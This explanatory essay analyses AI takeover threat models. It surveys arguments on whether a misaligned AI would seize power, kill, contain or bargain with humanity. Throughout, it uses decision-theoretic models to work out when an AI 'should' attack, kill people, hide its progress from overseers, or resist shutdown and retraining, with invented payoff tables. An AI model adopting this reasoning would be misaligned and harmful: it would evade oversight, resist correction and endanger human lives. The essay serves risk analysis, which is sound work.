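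In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that it lets us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, whether an AI would gain more power by controlling a shipping company or a biology laboratory depends on whether it wants to move goods or design proteins. This difficulty disappears if the AI could control everything, since that includes both. Tarsney accordingly finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His doubts should therefore reassure us much less about an AI that could seize the world than about one that could seize only a company.

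Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AIs would pursue their goals so relentlessly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, they become rivals. Grace accepts that agents who always do whatever best serves a fixed goal would tend to end up in such conflicts, but she argues that a system can be good at achieving something without taking every opportunity to do so. An AI that helps run Walmart could plan deliveries and forecast sales without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains, because its developers didn't train it to behave that way.

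Grace also points out that an AI usually needs long-term goals to have a reason to take over the universe. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game acquiring resources to play better. She thinks companies may have little reason to build AIs that plan centuries ahead, since people rarely plan that far ahead themselves. But companies do want help with projects that last for years, and a fast enough AI might be able to take control in less time than that, so a deadline protects people only if a takeover would take longer than the task.

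Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* has something in common with these objections. It examines how far power-seeking theorems support the claim that artificial agents will disempower humanity. All these philosophers can accept that more electricity would be useful to almost any AI, but they doubt that we can infer from this what an AI would do to get it.

### From wanting resources to seizing them

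As Thorstad's bank example showed, finding money useful doesn't make someone a robber. Some people are stopped by conscience, some are afraid of prison, and others already earn enough. An argument that resources are useful leaves out all of these considerations, so it can't show that an AI that would benefit from more land would take it by force.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so a misaligned AI that was capable of it would try. A critic replied that the same argument would apply to humans, who also have different goals from one another but mostly don't go to war. Dung answered that a person would plausibly try to take control of humanity if they could act as one with all their allies, didn't care at all about anyone else's freedom or welfare, and were powerful enough to win. He grants that if this person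 were less united with their allies or cared a little more about others, it would be hard to predict what they would do.

That answer shifts the question from whether power is useful to how an AI's situation compares with such a person's. Shulman (2010) gives a basis for this comparison in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, where he argues that an AI's decision to attack depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, from attacking successfully and from attacking and failing. An AI that could plausibly beat humanity but couldn't be confident of it would have less reason to attack than a much stronger one. Carlsmith's framework uses the same quantities and adds the AI's feelings, if any, about what it would have to do along the way.

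We can write this as an inequality. Let p be the AI's chance of success, W how much it values winning, F how bad failure would be for it, and C how much it values the best alternative that leaves humans in control. W should already take account of anything the AI dislikes about the methods it would have to use. Attacking is then worthwhile if

p × W − (1 − p) × F > C

or, rearranged to give the chance of success that the AI needs,

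p > (C + F) / (W + F).

In an essay from February 2025, Carlsmith illustrates these quantities with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Suppose that guilt and life as a fugitive would reduce the value of the money to $3 million, that getting caught would be as bad as losing $5 million, and that keeping her job is worth $2 million. An attempt is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −$1 million on average, so she should keep her job. Stealing would be worthwhile only if her chance of success were more than seven in eight.

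### One AI that should cooperate and one that should attack

Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as possible to study prime numbers, and it values a successful takeover at 100. If it tried and failed, its developer would retrain it to care about something else, which it values at −20. If it cooperates, the developer will let it use some spare computers, which it values at 30. It thinks it has a 5% chance of taking over, so the expected value of trying is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 = −14, far below 30. The AI should cooperate until its chance of success exceeds about 42%.

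A few years later, the same AI has become a superintelligence and its chance of success is 99%. An attack is now worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20 = 98.8, so it should attack, even though its goals and the developer's offer haven't changed. The developer could therefore have learned very little about what the stronger system would do from years of good behaviour by the weaker one. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) make the related argument that practical reasons for an AI to behave well are not enough to make it safe.

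A better offer could still change the outcome. If the AI wanted only enough computing power to check one conjecture, the spare computers might be worth 99 to it. Attacking would then make sense only if its chance of success were above 99.2%, so it should cooperate even if it were a superintelligence with a 99% chance of success. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between their gains from cooperation and their gains from a successful attack. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, adds that a violent takeover has drawbacks of its own.

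But when success is certain, the penalty for failure drops out of the inequality and any W greater than C is enough. Carlsmith uses this to explain one of Bostrom's stranger examples, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. The extra certainty is worth almost nothing to the AI, but it also gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith calls the example silly and finds that instructive, because it shows how easy a takeover has to be for such a weak motive to be enough.

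Even then, taking over might interfere with something else the AI values more. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you care about making one paperclip and also about spending the next week with your family. Taking over the world to make sure of the paperclip would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and building. You would probably stay with your family and accept a tiny doubt about the paperclip. An AI could be powerful enough to do both, but then the argument depends on it having even more power.

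The strength of the resource argument therefore depends on whether any AI will be able to take over easily. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities improve very quickly, but he doesn't think it's inevitable. By the time the first superintelligence arrives, slightly weaker AIs will already exist, and people may be using them to guard computer networks and watch for suspicious behaviour. He is less hopeful about situations in which several AIs could take over together, since the AIs that people relied on as guards might join in.

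### Winning without killing

The inequality compares a takeover with cooperation, not a violent takeover with a peaceful one, so an AI could satisfy it easily and still have no reason to kill anybody.

Violence can reduce the value of what an AI would gain by taking over. Carlsmith compares being given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy a kingdom with nuclear weapons to conquer it. You might want the first but not the second, even if you had no objection to killing. An AI that still depended on human workers would be in a similar position.

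Developers could also try to give an AI a strong aversion to killing, which would make any plan that involved killing less attractive to it. Carlsmith warns that a powerful AI with many possible plans could look for one that its aversion didn't cover. For example, an AI averse to killing people might still design another machine that would kill them. But if it had only one or two ways to take over, and each clearly involved killing, even a roughly trained aversion might be enough to stop it.

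An indifferent AI would have no such aversion, and by then it might not need human workers. Even so, it would kill people only if it preferred that to locking them out of its computers and power stations and building around them. If it wanted all the farmland, it would choose killing. If it could wait, or get its energy elsewhere, the choice would depend on how much trouble living people could cause it and how much effort it would take to stop them.

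## Is killing people easier than controlling them?

An AI could have all the energy and land it wanted and still see a reason to kill people, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks a second superintelligence could be a problem for the first, even if humanity alone might be no match for it. A rival with different goals could attack the first AI or claim part of what it wanted. Soares expects that killing the people who might build such rivals would be easier for the first AI than making everything it built robust against them.

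In a footnote, he considers surveillance, which would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while clever people did their best to evade it. He thinks killing them sounds much simpler.

This is the best argument for killing as a means, because it still applies if the AI can get its metal from asteroids. Even an AI that only wanted to run one laboratory would be worse off if a rival took the laboratory's electricity.

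Some readers doubted that people could build an AI capable of threatening a superintelligence. One argued that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at building the next generation of AI, so it should worry more about whether its own successors would share its goals. Another replied that it could face both problems. The first reader answered that a human-built rival would matter only if AI progress hit a ceiling not far above human level, since otherwise the older machine would keep extending its lead. That seems right for a machine that has had years to grow, but it is less convincing for one in its first few months, when its lead might be small and people might still control most of the world's computers.

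### Destroying and governing

The readers who changed Hanania's mind argued that an AI wouldn't need to predict a whole society to destroy it. One compared the problem with driving from Los Angeles to New York. The trip depends on thousands of other drivers behaving properly, but a driver can get there by heading north-east and avoiding the nearest cars, without predicting what everyone else will do. A government, by contrast, has to keep predicting accurately how millions of people will respond to every new tax, shortage or rumour for as long as it wants to stay in power. Hanania added that an AI would need only one effective way of killing people or threatening to.

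But an AI that only wants to prevent a rival from emerging doesn't have to govern people or predict how they would vote. It would have to know whether anybody was collecting computer chips, but it could leave people to run their own schools, markets and elections.

Killing everyone also takes more understanding than the driving example suggests. Other drivers don't change their plans to stop you reaching New York, but people who realised a machine was trying to kill them would do everything they could to stop it. Hanania also quotes Pinker's argument that science depends on experiments, which thinking faster doesn't speed up. He infers that an AI would need something like research institutions to find the best way to kill us, which would at least give people some time.

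The readers' point therefore applies best to an AI that is brilliant at science but mediocre with people. A true superintelligence would be better than any diplomat as well as any engineer, so a poor understanding of people wouldn't force it to kill them.

### How much would it take to watch everyone?

Christiano thinks Soares greatly overestimates how much trouble people would be. He says that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on the problem and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. He puts a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year. He doesn't derive these figures. Another commenter suggested giving each person several superintelligent guards, arguing that they wouldn't use much energy compared with human bodies and could also look after people's homes and machinery.

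A rough calculation supports this. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that the human brain runs on 20 watts. If an AI guard were as efficient as a brain, one guard for each of eight billion people would need 160 gigawatts, or roughly a twentieth of the electricity the world now generates. A human body uses about 100 watts, so five guards per person would use about as much energy as the people they watched. Those 40 billion guards would need less than a hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

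An AI that had just taken power wouldn't have the Sun's output, though, and its chips might be far less efficient than a brain. Participants in another forum discussion argued about this period, and one pointed out that a superintelligent machine isn't omniscient and that prisoners sometimes escape. If the AI cared about people 0.1% as much as it cared about everything else, it would still need to be about 99.9% sure that they couldn't overthrow it, or the danger of sparing them would outweigh the benefit. People might have chips that the AI didn't control, and after a bloodless coup they would have no obvious way to prove that they weren't planning a countercoup.

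Someone else suggested that AIs smarter than humans could watch every person all the time and notice any plan that people discussed or wrote down. A third participant estimated how much attention each person would get. At the moment of takeover, the AI might be able to process 10¹⁶ tokens in six months, a token being a word or part of one. Shared among eight billion people, that is about five tokens per person per minute. People speak about 16,000 words a day, which averages about 15 tokens a minute over day and night, so the AI could follow only a third of what they said. If it watched only the tenth of the population best able to threaten it, it would have about 50 tokens a minute for each of them, which is enough to cover their speech.

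The person who had proposed constant monitoring largely accepted this. They had been thinking of a later stage, when the AI already had robot armies and copies of itself across the solar system. They agreed that earlier on, killing a large share of humanity could plausibly raise the AI's chance of success by more than 0.1%. But it could also provoke opposition and remove people whose help the AI needed, so they weren't sure it would be worthwhile. The remaining disagreement was mostly about a few months.

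Soares could still object that the AI would have to watch people forever. If they had a 0.1% chance of overthrowing it each year, they would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within a thousand years, and killing them might look safer. But the yearly chance would presumably fall as the AI grew more powerful. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year, their total chance of success would never exceed about 0.2%, however long people survived.

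### Stopping a rival without killing anyone

An AI could also take away what people would need to build a rival AI. One commenter under Soares's post thinks an AI could very easily seize people's advanced processors, and would kill people purely for fear of a rival in only a very narrow range of cases. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of the most advanced chips. Only a few companies make them, and all of those companies depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Guarding a few dozen factories and data centres would be far easier than guarding eight billion people. The AI would still have to deal with the engineers who know how to build new chip factories, but such factories would be hard to hide.

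Another commenter proposed destroying all of humanity's technological infrastructure, because eight billion people without modern technology couldn't build a superintelligence. The same commenter admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. If most people starved, this option would hardly be gentler.

The caveman example does, however, show a limit of Soares's argument. A few million survivors on scattered farms could not build a rival for a very long time, and by then the AI would be far ahead of anything they could make. Fear of a rival gives an AI a reason to stop people from running advanced industry, but much less reason to hunt down the last of them. Extinction would therefore need some other cause, such as the loss of a habitable planet.

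### What a weak AI would lose

Christiano thinks weak AIs are more likely to kill people than strong ones. They might threaten people to make them back down and then have to carry out the threats, or they might have no other way to be sure that people weren't dangerous. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum essay, also predicts that less powerful AIs would kill a larger share of humanity, because it would be harder for them to be almost certain of succeeding without killing.

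But a weak AI would also need people to keep it running. According to The Spectator, even Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants what people produce. Suppose that taking everything would bring it 100 this year and only 10 in each later year, because people would then have little reason to produce more, while a tax would bring it 40 every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient, and so to behave like a rational autocrat. The tax has an even greater advantage over killing people, which would end production altogether. This reasoning protects people only while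 the AI wants their output, and Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm them as a side effect of other work.

A weak AI would also have to worry about punishment. In Thompson's simplest case, governments are strong enough to punish the AI, but they do so only when tolerating the harm would be worse for them than carrying out the punishment. They might let a small theft go, but almost any punishment would be worthwhile after a mass killing, so that is the crime they would be surest to punish.

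People would probably resist harder, too. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when one group in a conflict chooses to massacre another. In a 2010 version, Esteban and colleagues found that groups fight harder when they expect to be massacred if they lose. An AI that seemed to want only political control might therefore face less resistance than one that people knew wanted them dead.

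Human coups offer some support for this. The discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* includes the claim that coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy. Several commenters thought coups were a poor guide to AI because people who seize a government want a population to rule. Someone replied that rulers of countries that live off minerals need very few of their citizens. One commenter answered that such rulers still have to sell the minerals abroad, and foreign governments may sanction them for murdering too many people.

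Esteban and colleagues' study of mass killings gives the commenters' worry some empirical support. They predict that such killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labour is unproductive, and their data on countries and ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. An AI with capable robots would be like a ruler with a lot of oil and little use for workers. But many oil-rich countries have never had a mass killing, and the researchers also identify conditions that are harder to apply to a machine, such as rules about how groups share the revenue.

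### Is there a dangerous range in between?

The AI most likely to kill may be one that no longer needs people but could still be threatened by them. No existing system is that powerful. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). So any comparison of killing with containment has to use invented numbers.

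Suppose that lasting control of the world is worth 100 points to an AI that is indifferent to people. A 20% chance of losing it then counts as a loss of 20 points. The weak AI in the table depends on human workers. The middling AI has enough robots to replace them, but people could still defeat it. The strong AI has industry across the solar system. Its losses from containment are set at a billionth for upkeep and a billionth for remaining risk, roughly the upper end of Christiano's guesses.

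| Invented losses, in points | Failed attempt | Lost labour | Upkeep | Remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI kills people | 30 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 62 |
| Weak AI contains people | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Middling AI kills people | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Middling AI contains people | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Strong AI kills people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong AI contains people | 0 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 |

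The middling AI should kill people. The weak AI should contain them, mainly because it needs their work, but it would still expect to lose 45 of its 100 points. It therefore shouldn't try to take over if cooperating with people would bring it more than 55.

The strong AI should too, by a margin of two ten-millionths of a point. Being stronger makes the decision matter so little to the AI that even a slight fondness for people could reverse it, as Christiano argued, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to spare anyone.

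The results for the weaker AIs depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the weak AI acquired enough robots to cut its loss of labour from 30 points to 5, it would lose 37 points by killing people, and killing would become the better choice. If the middling AI could seize the world's advanced chips and so reduce its remaining risk from 6 points to half a point, it would lose 5.5 points by containing people, slightly less than by killing them.

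Whether an actual AI would pass through such a range depends largely on whether it could replace human workers before it was safe from human resistance. If it could, there would be a period when it could do without people and had a serious reason to kill them. If it became safe while it still needed their work, there would be no such period. Nobody knows which would come first. Making chips takes a long supply chain, and replacing everyone in it could take a while, but an AI could be vulnerable to sabotage even without an army of robots.

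One commenter on the forum essay thinks extinction is most likely to come from an AI in this range. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about sabotage or a competing AI, and getting rid of people would make the rest of its plans much more predictable. The commenter could imagine people surviving a takeover only if a single AI improved so quickly that keeping them alive took almost no effort. Many of Soares's critics think such a sudden jump is unlikely. If they're right that AI will improve gradually, it could spend longer in the dangerous range.

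A gradual rise also gives an AI the option of waiting. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs slowly build up power, killing people at the end hardly improves the AIs' chances, and killing them earlier would only have added uncertainty and provoked a stronger response. People who trust an AI don't try to stop it, so it might complete its rise without a fight. But I find no decisive reason to expect such trust, and Hanania doubts that an AI could just hold on to its wealth like a robber baron, since it would be vulnerable to people striking back and would need to act first.

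A reason to kill many people is not necessarily a reason to kill everyone. One question in the same discussion was whether killing 90% of humanity would help an AI much more than killing 30%. If most of the danger to the AI came from armies and AI laboratories, the additional deaths might help it very little.

### When AIs fight one another

If there are several AIs, even a strong one might be back in the dangerous range. Christiano's main worry about extinction is that AIs at war might be unable to risk any delay. If keeping people alive lowered the strong AI's chance of beating an equally strong rival by one percentage point, its expected loss from sparing them would be five million times its loss from containment in the table.

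Rivals also give an AI a reason to act while it is still weak. Imagine an AI that has a 40% chance of taking over now and would have a 90% chance in a year. If it had no rivals, it should wait. But if there were a 70% chance that another AI would take over first, waiting would give it only a 27% chance, so it should act now. It would then be attempting a takeover when it might see mass killing as its best hope. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that risky plans look better to an AI that fears a rival's coup.

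The essay adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. If each of ten AIs had an independent 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is about 40%. Another commenter thought the number of AIs mattered much less than the power of the leading one, because almost any misaligned AI that still had to worry about people would gain from their deaths. The number matters more if, as the essay assumes, killing would help some AIs and hurt others.

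Thompson is more hopeful about competition. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much from them will lose their future output to its rivals, so it has a reason to take less. But this works only if people can leave and the AIs want what they produce. In the wars that Christiano fears, the AIs want speed and raw materials, and people might be in the way of both.

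AIs might also stop fighting and divide the world between them. One commenter on Soares's post expects rival AIs to cooperate in disempowering people even if they disagree about everything else, as colonial powers did while constantly fighting one another. Another sees no clear reason why AIs would cooperate more easily with each other than with humans. A settlement among AIs could leave people powerless, but it would end the race that made a few days' delay so dangerous.

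Such a settlement would also weaken the argument that an AI would kill people because they are hard to monitor. As someone pointed out in the discussion about surveillance, an AI that couldn't tolerate people for that reason should be even less willing to tolerate another superintelligence, so it would have to keep fighting until it was the only one left. If it could monitor another superintelligence closely enough to live alongside it, it could monitor humans too.

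## Would bargaining and trade serve an AI better than force?

Rival AIs might divide the world between them because a war would use up part of what they were fighting over. An AI and humanity would have the same reason to make a deal. Most disputes between countries end without a war, and political scientists' explanation for this also applies to AI, at least up to a point.

### The bargaining model of war

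In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so if they could foresee roughly how it would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. His answer relies on the bargaining model of war.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the world's land, energy and computers. Treat all of this as a prize worth 1. The AI has a chance p of winning a war and taking everything, but fighting would cost it a share of the prize, c(AI), and would cost humanity a share c(human). On average, the AI can expect p − c(AI) from a war, so it should prefer any deal that gives it more than that. Humanity can expect 1 − p − c(human), so it should prefer any deal that leaves the AI with less than p + c(human). Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a war if the AI's share is between

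p − c(AI) and p + c(human).

The distance between these limits is the two sides' combined losses from war. If there are any such losses, some division of the prize is better for both sides than fighting.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and fighting a war would make the AI lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize and humanity 15%. The AI should accept any share above 40%, and humanity should let it have any share below 65%. An equal split would give each side 50%, which is more than the 40% the AI could expect from war or the 35% humanity could.

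Now suppose the AI is a superintelligence with a 99.9% chance of winning, and a war would cost it only 0.01% of the prize. It can expect 99.89% from fighting, so people can't claim more than 0.11%. If the prize were all the land on Earth, everyone would have to share an area about the size of Tunisia. (Whether people could live on so small a share depends on the prize, since 0.11% of the Sun's energy would be vastly more than they use now.)

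People can claim at most the AI's chance of defeat plus the damage the war would do to it, or (1 − p) + c(AI). Their own losses don't raise that limit. The more they would suffer in a war, the worse the deal they should be willing to accept, so an AI that bargained hard could leave them with much less than Tunisia.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a slightly different version of the model in which war destroys part of the prize. If war would destroy 20%, an AI with an even chance of winning can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. An AI certain to win would still get only 80%, so people could bargain for up to 20% even with no chance of winning.

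This gives people a reason to make conquest destructive. For decades, Switzerland kept its bridges and tunnels ready for demolition so that an invader couldn't use them, and people could prepare to wreck their chip factories in the same way. But a superintelligence could look for a weapon that spared whatever it wanted, such as a virus that killed people but left power stations intact.

An AI doesn't have to be kind for bargaining to work. It could get its share by threatening people, without ever having to carry out the threat.

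### Disagreeing about who would win

Goldstein thinks war between AIs and humans is more likely than the basic model suggests. To reach a deal, the two sides have to roughly agree on who would win, and each has to trust the other to keep its word.

Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning a war at 80% and people put theirs at 70%. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, the AI won't accept less than 70% of the prize and people won't accept less than 60%. Those demands add up to 130%, so they can't make a deal. A little overconfidence wouldn't prevent one. If each side put its chance at 55%, each would insist on only 45%, leaving 10% to bargain over.

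Governments have made this mistake, and Goldstein gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He expects the mistake to be easier to make with AI. Developers often measure their systems with multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over control of computer networks, with weapons that nobody has used before, and biological weapons might do nothing to a machine. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Developers also have little idea how their systems arrive at a plan, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something new elsewhere.

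Goldstein admits that two sides can agree on the odds of a war even when its outcome is hard to predict. But he thinks AIs and humans might analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people would assume an AI would always be docile. Someone who is certain that humanity would win sees no reason to offer an AI anything.

A superintelligence would presumably judge the odds in a conflict better than people could, but it would also have to convince them. If it had secretly gained access to a country's power grid, it could prove this by turning off the lights, but engineers would then start locking it out. If it only described what it could do, people might suspect a bluff, since a weaker AI would have reason to make the same claim.

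### Promises from a growing power

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which fast growth in an AI's power could cause even if everybody agreed on the odds.

Suppose people and an AI have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year keeps both. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 95% chance next year. A war in either year would cost each side 10. If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 from a war, so people would get at most 15. Waiting is worth at most 115 to people, so they do better by attacking now.

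The AI can expect only 30 from this war and would much rather avoid it. It could let people have everything this year and promise them 60 next year. Over the two years, people would get 160 and the AI 40, which is better for both than fighting. But people know that the AI will have no reason to keep its promise next year.

Slower growth would solve the problem. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 20% to 30%, people could still claim up to 80 next year, so peace would be worth up to 180. Goldstein cites a later paper, from 1996, in which Fearon argues that rational governments can often bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

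Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow quickly. Developers get fairly predictable improvements when they use much more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, though tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. AI could also help build better AI, which might speed up every later improvement.

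An AI in this position would have a reason to hide its progress, so that people wouldn't attack while they still could. If people suspected this, they might not believe reassuring test results, and the commitment problem would make the disagreement about the odds worse.

Some deals would change the balance of power. If an AI let people install an off switch, it would have less to bargain with afterward, as would people if they let the AI improve itself. A compromise wouldn't avoid this, because an AI allowed to improve itself a little would be a little stronger in the next round of talks.

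In the two-year example, people have the strongest reason to start the war. An AI that expected them to attack might strike first out of fear if surprise improved its odds. Once an AI is far stronger than humanity, people can't gain anything by attacking early, so this cause of war disappears, but by then they have also lost most of their bargaining power.

### Keeping a war limited

Two sides at war can still avoid total war. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the side that chose limited war gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

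Each side would rather fight a limited war if it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often settle such questions without talking, by relying on focal points, which are choices that stand out to both sides. People asked to pick the same positive number as each other without communicating tend to choose 1. Similarly, armies have stopped at rivers and coastlines and refrained from using poison gas because each side could guess where the other expected it to stop.

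Focal points usually require the two sides to have something in common. A government may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own. An AI might have no cities, civilians or farmland for people to spare in return. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where it would be hard to attack them without killing people nearby. Goldstein concludes that a war between humans and AIs could easily become total.

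This is more convincing as a claim about the first such war than as a permanent fact about machines. An AI might not have children, but it could have computers it wanted to keep running, and the two sides could agree on a list of power stations and data centres that neither would attack. Such an agreement would be harder to reach once fighting had started.

### Goldstein's remedies

Most of Goldstein's proposals follow from his diagnosis. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he recommends better measurements of what AI systems can do, more research into how they work internally, and war games that include them. He would limit how fast AI improves and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, he suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a price list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. He adapts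 the price list from one the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear powers in 1955.

Some of Goldstein's proposals are in tension with each other. He wants AIs to think in many different ways, so that they find it hard to cooperate against humanity, but he also wants them to think more like humans. He hopes AIs will feel loyal to existing countries, yet he also considers building them a democratic state, because democracies rarely fight one another. Giving AIs a territory full of computers might create a border for both sides to respect, but it would also make AIs more powerful, and he says sudden increases in power cause wars.

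The larger limitation is that Goldstein is writing about AI of roughly human ability. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side suffers less from a conflict as the gap in power grows. So we can't conclude from his work whether a superintelligence would prefer a deal. His work is still relevant because weaker AIs would probably come first, and a war with them could begin before a superintelligence existed.

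### Giving AIs something to lose

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib look for a legal solution. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts with a game in which humans and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans can attack simply by switching the AI off or retraining it to want something else. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals, so it needn't involve killing. The game's payoffs are invented, but their order matters.

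| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by doing nothing. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So humans do better by attacking no matter what the AI does, and the same is true of the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

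Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into this game. A company owns its AI and can delete it at will. If the AI shares, say, 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the company if the AI resists. Threatening the AI with punishment won't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from many more people, so it would have a reason to attack everyone who might retaliate.

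People could try giving AIs a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this would raise an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and reduce its owners' from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. But the solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but then it would have a reason to attack them. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since any gain for the AI is a loss for them.

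Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make small deals that courts can enforce and that benefit both sides every time. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then design another one. Salib and Goldstein don't expect a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other to work, because if an AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case.

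Suppose trade brings each side 500 a year on top of the 3,000 it gets from peace. After five years, peace has been worth 5,500 to each side, more than either could have seized by attacking. Salib and Goldstein claim that trade can make cooperation the best strategy for both. In this example, though, cooperation is best only for a side that expects the other to cooperate, since a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting.

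Another advantage of letting an AI own property is that it could then be fined, which would give courts some way to deter it from fraud or violence.

### What if the AI outgrows the law?

A contract depends on someone being able to enforce it. An AI that the police could overpower has a reason to keep its agreements, but a much stronger one could take what it was promised, withhold what it owed, and seize control of the courts. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this and limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", around human level with wide margins on either side. They say that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them.

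*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Trust is stable only while the AI does better by cooperating. Once it would do at least as well by fighting, people's best move is to shut it down first, and conflict is the only equilibrium.

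Rights might even bring that moment closer. An AI that earns computing time by designing vaccines can use that time to become more capable, so a series of fair trades could produce the shift in power that worried Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to empower themselves less serious than it looks, because the same rights give AIs a growing stake in peace.

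*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving a superintelligence inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers it needs to exist. One reason it gives for a superintelligence to stay loyal after getting these rights is that they would protect AIs from each other as well as from humans. If several AIs are about equally strong, each has a reason to stop any other from taking over, and a shared legal system is a way to do that with few resources.

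That helps only if no single AI can beat all the others combined. Even AIs that needed laws among themselves might not need to extend those laws to people.

### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett has developed the case for law-abiding AIs further in online debates. He accepts that AIs could become much more powerful than people, but he thinks it would usually be easier for them to get rich than to seize control. They could sell their work, invest the proceeds and become far richer than humans without overthrowing anyone. He makes an exception for an AI vastly stronger than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs.

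Barnett points out that human weakness, usually treated as a reason to worry, also makes an attack less useful to an AI. Jeff Bezos could easily defeat a minimum-wage worker, but he has no reason to rob one, because the worker has little to take and is no threat to him.

The larger the share of wealth AIs already own, the less they would gain by seizing the rest. Suppose AIs lawfully own 99% of everything and people own the remaining 1%. Seizing that 1% would increase the AIs' holdings by about a hundredth. If they would lose everything by failing, they should try it only if their chance of failure was below 1%. If people owned just 0.1%, the chance of failure would have to be below 0.1%.

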